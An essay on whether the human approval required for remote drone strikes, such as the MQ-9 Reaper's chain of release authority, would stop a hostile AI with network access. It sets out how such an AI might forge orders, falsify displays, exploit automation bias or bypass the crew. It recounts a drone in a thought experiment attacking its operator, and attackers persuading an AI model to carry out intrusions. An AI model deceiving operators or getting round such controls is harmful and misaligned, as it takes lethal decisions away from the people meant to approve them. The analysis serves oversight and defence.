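# Whether human weapons-release authority would stop a hostile AI with network access

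## How a remote drone strike is authorised

An armed drone is an aircraft that carries weapons but no crew. The larger military types, such as the United States Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper, are flown by people who may be working by satellite link from another continent. Before a Reaper fires, several people have to approve the strike, and one of them has to pull a trigger. Those who doubt that an AI system could turn such weapons on human beings often argue that a person would still have to approve the strike, whatever the software did.

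How much protection human authorisation gives depends on what the approval consists of, who gives it, and how it passes from one person to the next. It also depends on the adversary, which here is a hostile AI, meaning an AI system that pursues harm to people against its operators' wishes and can act through computer networks. Because such a system cannot physically pull the trigger, it would have to interfere with the messages, pictures and commands that pass between the people involved, or influence the people themselves. This section therefore starts with the ordinary procedure.

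### One strike, from nomination to impact

Thompson's *Cleared hot* describes the sequence for the 432nd Wing, which flies Reapers from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The article comes from the wing's public affairs office and lists the MQ-1 Predator, which the Air Force retired in 2018, as still in service. It is therefore an official account, some years old, of the procedure working as intended. The rank required to approve a strike has probably varied since then with the theatre and the war, but the order of events seems less likely to have changed.

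The wing distinguishes deliberate from dynamic strikes. For a deliberate strike, staff nominate and vet the target in advance and send it through the Combined Air Operations Center, the headquarters that runs air operations in a region. They choose the weapon, estimate the civilian harm and settle the legal questions during planning. A dynamic strike starts from something the crew or troops find during the mission. Most of the wing's strikes are dynamic, and they follow the same procedures as close air support from a crewed jet.

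Rules of engagement are orders on when, against whom and with what force troops may act, and they govern every later step in authorising a strike. Commanders issue them beforehand and crews train on them, so a crew already knows the rules when a target appears.

When the crew finds what looks like a valid target, the pilot tells the joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), a service member qualified to direct air attacks in support of ground troops. The crew and controller then need positive identification, which American rules have often defined as "reasonable certainty" that the object in view is a lawful target. The Reaper can stay over one place for hours, which gives the crew time to study what the people there are doing.

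Meanwhile, the controller works with the ground force commander, the officer whose troops the strike supports. A targeteer, a specialist in matching weapons to targets, helps that commander estimate the likely harm to civilians. A judge advocate, a military lawyer, checks the strike against the law of armed conflict, including the rule of proportionality, which requires that the expected civilian harm not be excessive for the military gain. If the estimate and the legal check are acceptable, the commander seeks approval from the first one-star officer higher up the chain of command. In Thompson's account, that officer holds the release authority, which is the right, granted by a commander, to permit a crew to fire a weapon at a particular target.

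After receiving approval, the controller gives the crew a plan and a "nine-line", the standard attack brief, whose nine items include the target's location, elevation and description. The pilot briefs the sensor operator on how they will deliver the weapon. The controller then says "cleared hot", which permits the crew to release it. The crew runs its checklist, the pilot squeezes the trigger, and the aircraft releases a Hellfire, a laser-guided missile. The sensor operator holds the laser on the target until impact, and the missile homes in on the reflected light. The whole process can take a few minutes or several hours.

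The controller can call an abort at any point after the order to strike, before or after the missile is released. Before release, the crew holds fire until it receives a fresh clearance. After release, the sensor operator steers the missile to somewhere it will do no harm by moving the laser spot it follows.

The table shows the dynamic case. "Network" in the last column means any remote electronic channel, including radio, telephone, text chat, video and the satellite link to the aircraft. Thompson does not give the channel for every step, so some entries are inferences from the locations of the people involved.

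| Step | Who decides | On what information | What they check | Over a network? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nomination | Crew or ground troops | Aircraft video, reports from troops | Whether this is a candidate target at all | Yes for the crew, who see the target only through the aircraft's sensors |
| Rules of engagement | Ground force commander, with a military lawyer | Standing rules; reported facts about the target | Whether the rules permit force against this target, now | The facts mostly do; the crew knows the rules beforehand |
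| Positive identification | Crew and controller | Video, sometimes over hours; whatever troops nearby can see | Whether the target is lawful, to the required certainty | Yes, unless the controller or troops see the target directly |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Ground force commander, with a targeteer and a lawyer | Video, maps, data on the weapon's effects | Whether the expected harm is acceptable and proportionate | Mostly |
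| Commander's approval | First one-star officer in the chain of command | The ground force commander's request and supporting estimates | Whether the case justifies a strike | Probably, unless the officers share a room |
| Attack brief (nine-line) | Controller sends it, pilot accepts it | The approved plan | Whether crew and controller mean the same target and weapon | Yes |
| Clearance ("cleared hot") | Controller | The approval and the current view of the target | Whether the approved conditions still hold | Yes |
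| Checklist | Pilot and sensor operator | Cockpit displays | Whether aircraft, weapon and laser are ready | Aircraft data does; the checklist itself is local |
| Release | Pilot | Everything above | Nothing further from outside the cockpit | Yes, outward: the trigger pull becomes a command sent to the aircraft |
| Guidance to impact | Sensor operator; controller may order an abort | Live video | Whether the laser is on the target and the scene is unchanged | Yes, in both directions |

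Almost every entry in the last column is some form of yes, which would be true of even a perfectly run strike because the operation is remote. The controller can be an exception, since a controller "on the ground" is sometimes within sight of the target. One Reaper pilot told Thompson of striking enemy fighters 15 metres from friendly troops, who presumably knew what was in front of them. But Thompson also places the ground team for a dynamic strike inside a joint operations centre, where a controller may be watching the same video as the crew. The pilot, the sensor operator, the controller, the commander and the lawyer could then all be approving a strike based on video from one camera.

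The checks mostly concern whether the target is lawful, whether the harm is proportionate, and whether everyone involved means the same building. No step in the account tests whether the video is genuine or whether the voice on the radio belongs to the controller. A public affairs article could easily have left that out, and armed forces do have separate procedures for authenticating orders. Still, a positive identification is a judgement about what the video shows, made on the assumption that the video is genuine.

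Other drones have shorter approval chains. *Defining Autonomy*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a first-person-view drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into the target using its camera. The strike takes three to six people, among them a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. The roles are divided much as they are for a Reaper strike, but no lawyer or general is involved.

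### The pilot and the sensor operator

Two people operate the Reaper from a ground control station. The pilot, an officer, flies the aircraft, talks to the controller, accepts the clearance and pulls the trigger. The sensor operator, an enlisted aviator, runs the cameras and the laser. A Hellfire missile homes on the laser spot, so a Hellfire strike needs the sensor operator as well as the pilot, and the sensor operator can divert the missile after launch by moving the laser. The Reaper can also carry satellite-guided bombs, which don't need the laser and can't be diverted after release.

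The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), the manual for Reaper crews, gives the pilot in command final say over who may enter the control station and responsibility for keeping unapproved people out of the crew seats. The pilot who is flying normally takes the left seat, but the two consoles are similar enough that a pilot can fly from the right one if equipment fails. Missions outlast shifts, so crews change over in mid-flight, one position at a time, and each newcomer gets a briefing on the mission and the state of the aircraft. A pilot may therefore fire at a target that someone on an earlier shift identified.

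In non-critical phases of flight the minimum crew is one qualified pilot, and above 2,000 feet the sensor operator may be absent. An empty seat matters little during a quiet transit, but it shows that the aircraft can fly on one person's commands. Even with both seats occupied, the crew may not provide two-person control, in which each person can detect the other's error.

The manual also requires the aircraft to have two separate cameras at takeoff, at least one of them in the nose. The crew must have a working radio or an alternative suited to the mission, such as text chat, a land line or a satellite telephone. In controlled airspace, they must also have a telephone as a back-up. Crews are to use the cockpit recorders as much as possible. The Air Force presumably wrote these rules with equipment failure in mind, but crews can also use a second channel to check a message, provided that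 somebody doubts it.

### What "authorised" can mean

"Authorised" can mean any of three things when applied to a strike, and an adversary would have to deal with each differently.

Release authority is the legal right to order the strike. A person holds it through rank, delegation and the rules in force. A computer cannot acquire it by breaking into a network, and a forged order never has it. But this right exists only within the chain of command and makes no physical difference to the weapon.

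Authentication is proof that a message or command comes from the person or station named as its sender. A general with the authority to order a strike may telephone a crew that cannot tell who is calling. A more worrying case is someone without that authority who holds a general's credentials, because their message will pass every check on its origin.

The third is a technical lock, a device that keeps the weapon from firing until some condition holds. The clearest example is the permissive action link on many American nuclear weapons, a lock that keeps the weapon inert until someone enters a code. The crew must get that code from a higher authority, so it cannot use the weapon without that authority's approval.

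In Thompson's description of a Reaper strike, the controller relays the one-star officer's approval to the crew, who were already physically able to fire. The Reaper has a master arm switch, which on military aircraft generally guards against accidental release, but the crew can physically set it without the officer's approval. Whether the aircraft checks where a release command comes from depends on how it was engineered, not on who has authority to approve the strike.

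Even if the law requires a human to authorise every strike, the weapon might still fire without that authorisation.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons classify them by a person's role in the decision to fire. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not engage until a person approves. The Reaper strike above is an example. With a human on the loop, the weapon engages by itself unless a person stops it. Defences against incoming missiles often work this way, because a salvo can arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets, and nobody can intervene.

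That last arrangement has already killed people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a 2024 attack near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets within an area people had chosen. It is less clear how common such weapons are. According to CSIS, nobody has yet fielded a drone whose onboard software handles every step from goal to strike, though Russia has come closest. A weapon that picks its own targets needs no human approval at the moment of firing, so a hostile AI would have no approval to get around.

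The three labels describe how people use a weapon, so more than one can apply to the same hardware. A system may have one mode in which it waits for approval and another in which it doesn't, and an adversary that can change its settings might easily switch it from the first to the second.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American policy on autonomy in weapon systems is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The central rule of the January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), is that designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

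The directive sets out how the department may approve autonomous weapons, although many people read it as a promise to keep a human in the loop. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, told reporters at its release that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The wording on judgement is looser than the wording on procedure. Reviewers must verify that a design allows for human judgement "in the envisioned planning and employment processes", so a commander could exercise it by choosing the area and time and then releasing the weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels" has never been clearly defined.

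What the directive does impose is a review by senior officials. Two under secretaries of defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different trio must approve it again before fielding. Several categories escape this:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, as long as they have no autonomous mode
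- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, vehicles or vessels by firing at objects such as missiles and drones
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (jamming, for instance) against equipment

In cases of urgent military need the Deputy Secretary can waive the review altogether.

The definition of "semi-autonomous" comes closest to describing a human in the loop, but it is broader than it looks. A "specific target group" may be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a particular model. Homing missiles that lock on after launch also qualify if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen target. The classification depends on the department's intent. A weapon is semi-autonomous if its users intend to fire it only at targets an operator has selected, whatever else it can do. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous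 Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, attributes the trouble to a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The directive requires designers to include anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the possible consequences of unauthorised interference, and testing must allow for an adversary who adapts. Its definition of "failure" includes cyber-attacks, spoofing and infiltration of the supply chain. However, it aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which the Department of Defense explicitly says does not mean the lowest possible risk. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser-guided ones, so it does not cover the Hellfire in the strike above. The human approval in a Reaper strike comes from the rules of engagement and the procedures for close air support, so a stricter directive would not obviously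 make that approval harder to bypass.

The directive may be about to change, or may have changed already. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), of 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a yearly review after that. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, and the January 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. The memorandum calls for AI systems to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That is closer to keeping a person on the loop than to requiring a person's approval before the system acts. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Secretary of Defense that he worried foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to deliberately cause friendly fire or civilian deaths (Gallego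 (2026)).

Congress is drafting its own rules. A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control, and that the systems record how they selected targets. It would also ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it has no equally absolute ban for conventional weapons. The House committee's draft mostly leaves the details to the Pentagon. In the summer of 2026, the Arms Control Association judged it uncertain whether the Senate language would reach final passage.

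### Four things a hostile AI might do

The adversary is a hostile AI that has reached some, and possibly all, of the networks in the table. It may not have had to break in, because the targeting process already uses AI. CSIS describes the software that fuses sensor data and assigns targets as effectively part of the weapon. CSIS also reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon made one such product, the Maven Smart System, a formal programme to connect data across its forces.

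A hostile AI with network access could try to forge the approval, the attack brief or the clearance by sending messages that seem to come from the one-star officer, the commander or the controller. Authentication is the obvious defence. A crew that knows its rules of engagement may also balk at an order that makes no sense under them, even if it looks genuine.

A hostile AI could alter the video, map, coordinates or estimate of civilian harm shown on displays. A general could then issue a genuine order through the proper channel based on false information. Better authentication of orders would not prevent this, because the order would be authentic.

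A hostile AI could deceive operators by leading them to a wrong conclusion through a channel they have reason to trust. For example, targeting software could rank a wedding party as a militant gathering. The video may be genuine, and the officer who looks at it can in principle see the mistake. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. An adversary might well combine deception with altered displays, but they require different defences. Altered displays call for a second source of evidence, while deception calls for a person willing to disagree with the machine.

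A hostile AI could also bypass the crew by sending the weapon a firing command that never passes through the person meant to approve it. This would affect only the release step, when a trigger pull in Nevada is sent as a signal to an aircraft elsewhere. Forgery, false displays and deception all leave a person in the process who might refuse to fire. After a bypass, the crew may learn of the strike from its screens, too late to use its training, suspicion or knowledge of the law to prevent it.

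## Three answers: a real barrier, a weak one, or one that depends on engineering

Writers on military AI disagree about how much the need for human approval would hinder a hostile AI. Some think it is a real barrier, some think it is a weak one, and others think it protects people only if engineers have built certain features into the weapon and into the way its operators get their information. Few of these writers had exactly this adversary in mind. Pentagon officials have mostly been answering fears about autonomous weapons, and several of their critics worry more about overworked analysts than about a machine that tries to fool them. The numbered premises below apply each position to a hostile AI with network access.

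### Approval as a real barrier

Pentagon officials have made this case in terms very close to the present question. According to Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), they promised that American robots would not take over like SkyNet, the military computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, because a human being would always have the final say on lethal force. Spelled out, the argument runs:

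1. The weapon does not fire until a person acts.
2. That person sees the target, or at least evidence about it, and can judge what is there.
3. People refuse orders that are monstrous or that make no sense to them.
4. Each shot needs a new approval, so fooling one person once produces one bad strike and not a massacre.
5. A hostile AI would therefore have to win people over again and again, and the attack would end when somebody refused.

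Officials have kept repeating the promise. Hill and Gerras, in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, quote Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, as saying in November 2023, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force. Full stop." In June 2026 a defence official told a reporter that the department made sure "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

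Those two sentences make different commitments. A commander who launches a weapon that picks its own targets is still responsible for what it does, so Hicks's sentence could be true even if nobody approved the individual shot. The 2026 statement is closer to the argument above, but the official attributed the commitment to Directive 3000.09, which never requires a human in the loop. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the American position as requiring that commanders and operators be able to understand, intervene in and override a system. An operator with all three abilities could still learn of a shot only after the weapon had fired.

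Practice may be stricter than policy. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself. But Tan reports, from a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, that when the drone finds a possible target, an operator must still decide whether it attacks. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) similarly argues that human judgement remained central to targeting in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It treats the idea that machines had removed people from the loop as a persistent misunderstanding.

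Hill and Gerras, who teach at the U.S. Army War College, have reconstructed the reasoning behind the official position. In their account, people and machines each have valuable decision-making abilities that the other lacks, so they should perform better together than separately. This reasoning assumes that the machine shares people's goals, which a hostile AI would not. Human authority is a safeguard against a hostile AI only if the human can also stop it.

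Paul Scharre supplied that argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the Pentagon group that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09. He judged a weapon's danger by how likely it is to fail and how much damage it can do before a person regains control. Testing makes failure less likely, but complex systems still fail in ways nobody foresaw, and an enemy may be looking for them. Scharre counted hacking and enemy manipulation as causes of failure alongside ordinary software errors, so his argument covers hostile interference as well as accidents.

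Nobody can rule out failure, so much depends on how far it spreads. An autonomous weapon that goes wrong may keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Every copy of the weapon runs the same software, so a whole fleet may go wrong at once. A weapon that needs approval for each engagement stops when the person stops approving. Scharre compared the person to a circuit breaker, but unlike a breaker, which trips automatically, a person first has to notice that something is wrong.

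Scharre's argument suits weapons that fire a few carefully considered shots better than it suits the weapons Scharre expects. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre said the next several decades will probably bring large swarms of networked drones that adapt to events together without waiting for instructions. It is hard to picture a person approving every shot they fire.

The premise about refusal is based partly on the long history of soldiers refusing to fire on crowds. Rulers who depend on human troops risk mutiny, and so would a hostile AI that depended on human crews. The premise is also based on the best-known case of a person disbelieving a machine, which involved nuclear weapons.

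In September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker when early-warning satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Procedure required him to report an attack. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, real missiles would have appeared on Soviet ground radars as they came over the horizon, but the radars showed nothing. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at fifty-fifty, trusted his instinct, and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Sunlight reflecting off cloud tops had set off the alarm. Scharre argues that a machine in Petrov's position would have followed its programming.

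Petrov's case shows that a person can disbelieve a machine under extreme pressure. Ground radars helped by giving him independent information, meaning evidence that reaches the reviewer by a route the adversary does not control. In 1983 the "adversary" was a fault in the satellite system. Petrov also reasoned, as he later told interviewers, that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Even with both clues he was only half sure, and nobody was trying to deceive him. An adversary that also controlled the radar picture could have made it match the satellite warning.

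Petrov did not hold release authority either. He was one part of the warning system, and the Soviet leadership would still have had to decide how to respond to an alarm. One officer's correct guess is weak evidence of how people generally behave, especially since he is remembered partly because he guessed right.

### Approval as a weak barrier

The opposing case starts from the remoteness of the people who approve. It grants that they are conscientious, and doubts that their conscience has anything true to work on:

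1. In a remote strike, the people who approve know the target only through a network.
2. A hostile AI that controls the network controls what those people know.
3. People refuse when something looks wrong, and an adversary in that position can make sure that nothing does.
4. Where the trigger pull is itself a command sent over the network, the adversary may not need anyone's approval at all.
5. Approval therefore offers little protection against the one adversary that has taken over the network.

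The online essay *If you are worried about dangerous AI you should be in favour ...*, which calls for a ban on remote-controlled weapons, gives the boldest version of the answer that human authority is a weak barrier. It argues that remote-controlled and autonomous weapons are equivalent for AI safety, because an AI that is very good at hacking could take over either kind. Campaigns against "killer robots" had mostly targeted autonomous weapons, on the assumption that a human operator makes a weapon safer. If the essay is right, a Reaper drone flown by a full crew in Nevada should be banned too.

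Its example is an AI that decides to bomb the White House or the European Parliament. A malicious person might have told it to, or it might expect to reach some other goal more easily without those institutions. The AI would have a far better chance with many remotely controlled drones and artillery pieces in the world than if only people on the spot could drop bombs. The essay adds that a human pilot "would hopefully not bomb their own seat of government", even if the orders sounded plausible.

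So the essay agrees with the Pentagon that a person would refuse such an order, at least if that person is a pilot who is physically there, but it disagrees about remote crews. A pilot over Washington can look out of the window, and no intruder on a network can change the view. A crew watching the same city on a screen might believe it was looking at an enemy headquarters. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because crews of modern jets often attack coordinates or a sensor image without seeing the target themselves, though they would probably still know which country they had taken off from. The example also makes refusal easy, since few real orders are as plainly monstrous as an order to bomb one's own parliament. A hostile AI might have reasons to choose a target that looked routine.

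The essay primarily recommends an international treaty banning both kinds of weapon. Without one, it recommends small arsenals, stricter oversight of purchases, and weapons that people must arm by hand, on orders sent through command chains as close to unhackable as possible. It also recommends making more destructive weapons harder to operate remotely. These fallback measures assume that human involvement can protect people after all, if the hardware requires it.

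The essay assumes an AI with great hacking ability and doesn't try to show that one exists. That assumption has become easier to accept. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli describes a controlled evaluation in which an advanced AI model combined several vulnerabilities to move through simulated company networks. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, then warned that such models would fundamentally reshape cyber operations within months. Neither was about military targeting networks, which may be harder to enter and which armed forces often keep separate from the internet.

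*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, focuses on false information. Its title refers to Stuxnet, malware that fed false readings to technicians at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. In the essay's scenario, people believe they are still in charge because their screens show that they are. By the time they find out otherwise, the AI can turn military drones on them or release an engineered virus. This AI has fooled its overseers and already runs almost everything, including automated laboratories, which is far more than access to one targeting network. The scenario is therefore a poor guide to how likely such an attack is, but it does illustrate why a person whose screen looks normal would have no reason to refuse.

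The neuroscientist Uri Maoz reaches a similar conclusion without assuming an intruder. Maoz's April 2026 essay for MIT Technology Review appeared in the magazine's Italian edition as *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra basata sull’IA è un’illusione* ("why it is an illusion to think that humans can intervene in an AI-based war"). Maoz's reason is that nobody fully understands how these systems work inside. According to a reply, *Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, Maoz considers the debate about humans in the loop a comforting distraction from an "intention gap" between what AI systems calculate and what people want from them. An operator can approve a recommendation that looks sensible without knowing what the system was pursuing when it made it. With a hostile AI, the gap would be deliberate, and the system would have a motive to hide it.

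The reply connects Maoz's worry to a real strike early in the war in Iran, when American forces hit a girls' school. A preliminary military investigation concluded that they had relied on outdated intelligence that didn't reflect the building's long-standing use as a school. Publicly available satellite images would have shown a sports field beside it. The head of U.S. Central Command has confirmed that the campaign used advanced AI tools to process intelligence, but that doesn't establish that AI caused this mistake. The investigation does support the premise that people decide what to approve based on the information they are given. The school passed through the whole approval process as a target because of an old database entry that nobody had planted, and deliberately false information could presumably have the same effect.

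Other critics think the person would fail even with accurate information. Hill and Gerras expect AI to produce decisions faster than people can consider them. Officers who can't slow the flow will improvise, perhaps by approving recommendations in batches, deferring to the machine, or changing its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. Approving in batches turns a human in the loop into a human on the loop, even though everyone still says "in the loop". One Israeli user of Lavender, an AI system that reportedly selected bombing targets in Gaza, described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

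Hill and Gerras think weapons that decide without people are probably inevitable, and that an AI designed to weigh the risk to human beings might choose more compassionately than a rushed officer. But removing people from the decision would make a hostile AI harder to stop, because no one would be left who might object. Hill and Gerras may still be right about how rushed officers decide.

The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that human correction works well when errors are visible, delay does little harm and people can revisit a decision. Combat meets none of these conditions, so a last-minute override is the least trustworthy way to catch an algorithm's mistake, although that is when people usually want one. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* adds that relying on the human for protection creates a false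 sense of security. If so, human approval could be harmful as well as inadequate, because an organisation that trusts it may spend less on other safeguards.

### Approval that depends on engineering

Some writers accept much of what both camps say and conclude that they are talking about different weapons:

1. A rule that a person must approve has no physical effect on a weapon. Some mechanism has to hold the weapon back.
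2. A mechanism that the AI can alter, or can persuade, gives no protection against that AI.
3. Even a mechanism beyond the AI's reach will let through an approval that a person gave on false information, so the reviewer needs independent information too.
4. Weapons differ in both respects, and only testing shows where a particular weapon stands.

On this account, human approval protects people from a hostile AI only when a mechanism outside the AI enforces it and the reviewer has independent information. If either is missing, approval is a custom that the AI can ignore.

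Human control of some weapons seems to depend on custom. According to Tan, certain weapons that could operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Tan attributes the limits on the Altius drone partly to the system's design and partly to operating procedure. The balance between the two matters because a hostile AI that reached the drone's software might be able to undo a setting, but it could simply ignore a procedure.

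A famous story about a drone depends on the same distinction. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then head of AI test and operations for the U.S. Air Force, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In the story, the drone's software earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had to approve each attack and sometimes refused. The software learned that refusals reduced its score, so it attacked the operator. When its trainers penalised it for that, it attacked the communications tower that carried the refusals.

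News outlets around the world reported this as a test, but the Air Force denied that it had taken place. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. He said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military that the Air Force had never run, though he considered the outcome plausible. Stratton and Kehrt, in the military news site The War Horse, accurately describe it as a possibility that Hamilton talked about. Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws* objected that the denial missed the point, since the way the U.S. military develops and buys AI could still lead to that outcome.

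Hamilton's story helps clarify what "the final say" means, though it is not evidence about real drones because the events never happened. If the weapon had stayed locked until the operator approved each shot, the drone could not have fired at the operator, and killing the operator would have left no one to approve its other shots. The plot works only because the drone can fire without permission unless the operator objects, and nothing enforces the operator's objection.

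Oktenli has proposed a way to supply the missing part. He starts from the gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority a machine exercises in the seconds before anyone can intervene. In his view, American policy describes a requirement but provides no mechanism for meeting it. The White House memorandum of June 2026, for example, calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which a hostile AI by definition does not do.

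Oktenli describes three ways the gap opens. A machine may complete an action before its supervisor has time to review it. A series of individually harmless steps may add up to serious harm, which a check on each step would miss. Or someone may persuade the machine to abandon its own restraint. As an example of the third, he cites an intrusion that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. State-linked attackers convinced an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise, and the model then carried out most of an attack on about thirty organisations, with people intervening at only a handful of points.

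His first design property is to enforce permission outside the AI, at the point of action. The AI may propose a strike, but a separate device checks whether the strike is authorised, preferably using hardware that the AI doesn't control. Persuasion doesn't work on the device, even if an adversary can talk the AI into anything.

The second property is that the system must wait for a fixed period before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation has not arrived by the end of it. Hamilton's drone lacked this feature. A weapon that had it would stay idle if its operator were cut off or killed.

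The third is to give the system less freedom as the stakes rise. It might move or collect more sensor data without approval, but it would need a person's explicit approval for a strike that risks irreversible harm, such as one near protected civilian buildings. It would also hand the decision to a person whenever trust in its inputs fell or the proposed action didn't match its own assessment. The operator would then have four outcomes to follow: the system acts, hands over, holds or aborts.

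Oktenli's first two properties would be the strongest protection against a hostile AI that tries to bypass the crew, provided the AI cannot also reach the separate device. The third is harder to rely on. If the AI itself determines when to call for a person, a hostile AI need never do so. Even if it does hand over the decision, the person may see the same false picture. Oktenli writes mainly about what a machine may do and says little about what the reviewer sees, so independent information has to come from another source.

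The strike on the school in Iran suggests that making such information available isn't enough. Anyone could see the satellite pictures, and they evidently didn't stop the strike. Somebody has to have the time and the duty to look. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would also require autonomous weapons to give their controllers adequate monitoring data, according to the Arms Control Association. That provision is closer to an engineering requirement than the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment". But monitoring data from the weapon itself would help little if a hostile AI had taken over the weapon.

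If protection depends on such details, someone has to test for them. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, and testers have traditionally counted it a success when they gained access to something they shouldn't have. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) propose also counting it a success when the tester gets an AI-enabled system to act against its purpose, even if no one has broken in.

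Their running example is an AI assistant that sorts security alerts for human analysts. An adversary plants material that leads the assistant to mark a serious alert as minor. The analysts make no mistake, because they never see the alert. The same could happen in targeting if software decided which doubts about a target to show a commander.

The paper names human confirmation of high-impact decisions as a possible defence, but it also lists human-AI interaction as one way an adversary can influence a system. Human review is therefore a security control that can fail, and testers should try to defeat it. One of the paper's example objectives is that a system should never take a destructive action without human authorisation. For a drone strike, a tester would need a stricter objective, for example that no reviewer approves a target they would have rejected with accurate information.

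Allahbakhsh and colleagues would count an error as a successful attack only if the adversary has a feasible route, the assumptions about its capabilities are stated, the change in behaviour is observable, and an objective that matters is harmed. The result may be a rate instead of a yes or no, since both AI systems and people behave differently from one trial to the next. A reviewer who catches nine false targets in ten might be acceptable in an office but appalling in a drone unit, and the paper makes the general point that even a moderate chance of failure matters when the consequences are severe. Its example is a security office, so it provides a way to test human review of strikes but no evidence about how the review would perform.

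Several writers add that such work has to happen early. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, warned in 2018 that it is probably too late by the time a decision reaches the human operator, and said that designers should build in safeguards from the start. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues for certification before the government awards a contract, so that the military and Congress can see the design choices that later oversight will depend on. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) argues for focusing less on where the human sits in the loop and more on how much control the human keeps.

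Armed forces have a serious reason to resist some of this, because an enemy could use radio jamming to stop any weapon that needs continued approval. Russia's V2U attack drone can reportedly find and strike targets with no radio link, and the Ukrainian drones that hit Russian airfields in June 2025 could keep flying towards their targets after losing the signal. Oktenli answers that commanders won't trust a system in battle unless they can limit what it does. That is plausible for an army with time to choose its equipment, but both sides in Ukraine have had strong incentives to choose weapons that keep working without a link, and other armies may well do the same in a long war.

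### The questions of fact

The three positions disagree less about values than about how weapons and people behave. Six questions would go a long way towards settling the matter:

1. Can anyone fire the weapon without its crew? If so, the crew's judgement cannot protect anyone from that weapon, however good it is. Penetration tests of weapons are the most direct evidence.
2. Can a crew recognise a forged order? Authentication aside, an order to bomb one's own capital would arouse suspicion at once. An order to hit the wrong compound in a war zone might not.
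3. Do reviewers notice that what they are shown is false? Petrov doubted a false alarm, and the people who approved the strike on the school did not catch a false record. If reviewers seldom notice without independent information, the Pentagon's case loses much of its force.
4. How often do people overrule a machine's recommendation? Experiments on trust in machines bear on this. If people defer even when the evidence in front of them contradicts the machine, then better evidence will help less than advocates of engineering hope.
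5. Does a second person add protection? If everyone who approves a strike relies on one video feed, a single falsehood could mislead them all, which engineers call a common-cause failure: one fault that defeats several safeguards at once.
6. Does approving each shot limit the damage? Scharre's circuit breaker works if every request brings a fresh chance of refusal. The arithmetic changes if the person who believed the first lie goes on believing it, or if one approval covers a whole group of targets.

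## Whether the weapon can be fired without the crew

A command from another sender could release a drone's missile even if the crew recognised every forged order, noticed every altered picture and overruled every bad recommendation. Whether the crew can be bypassed is therefore the first question, before how well its members judge.

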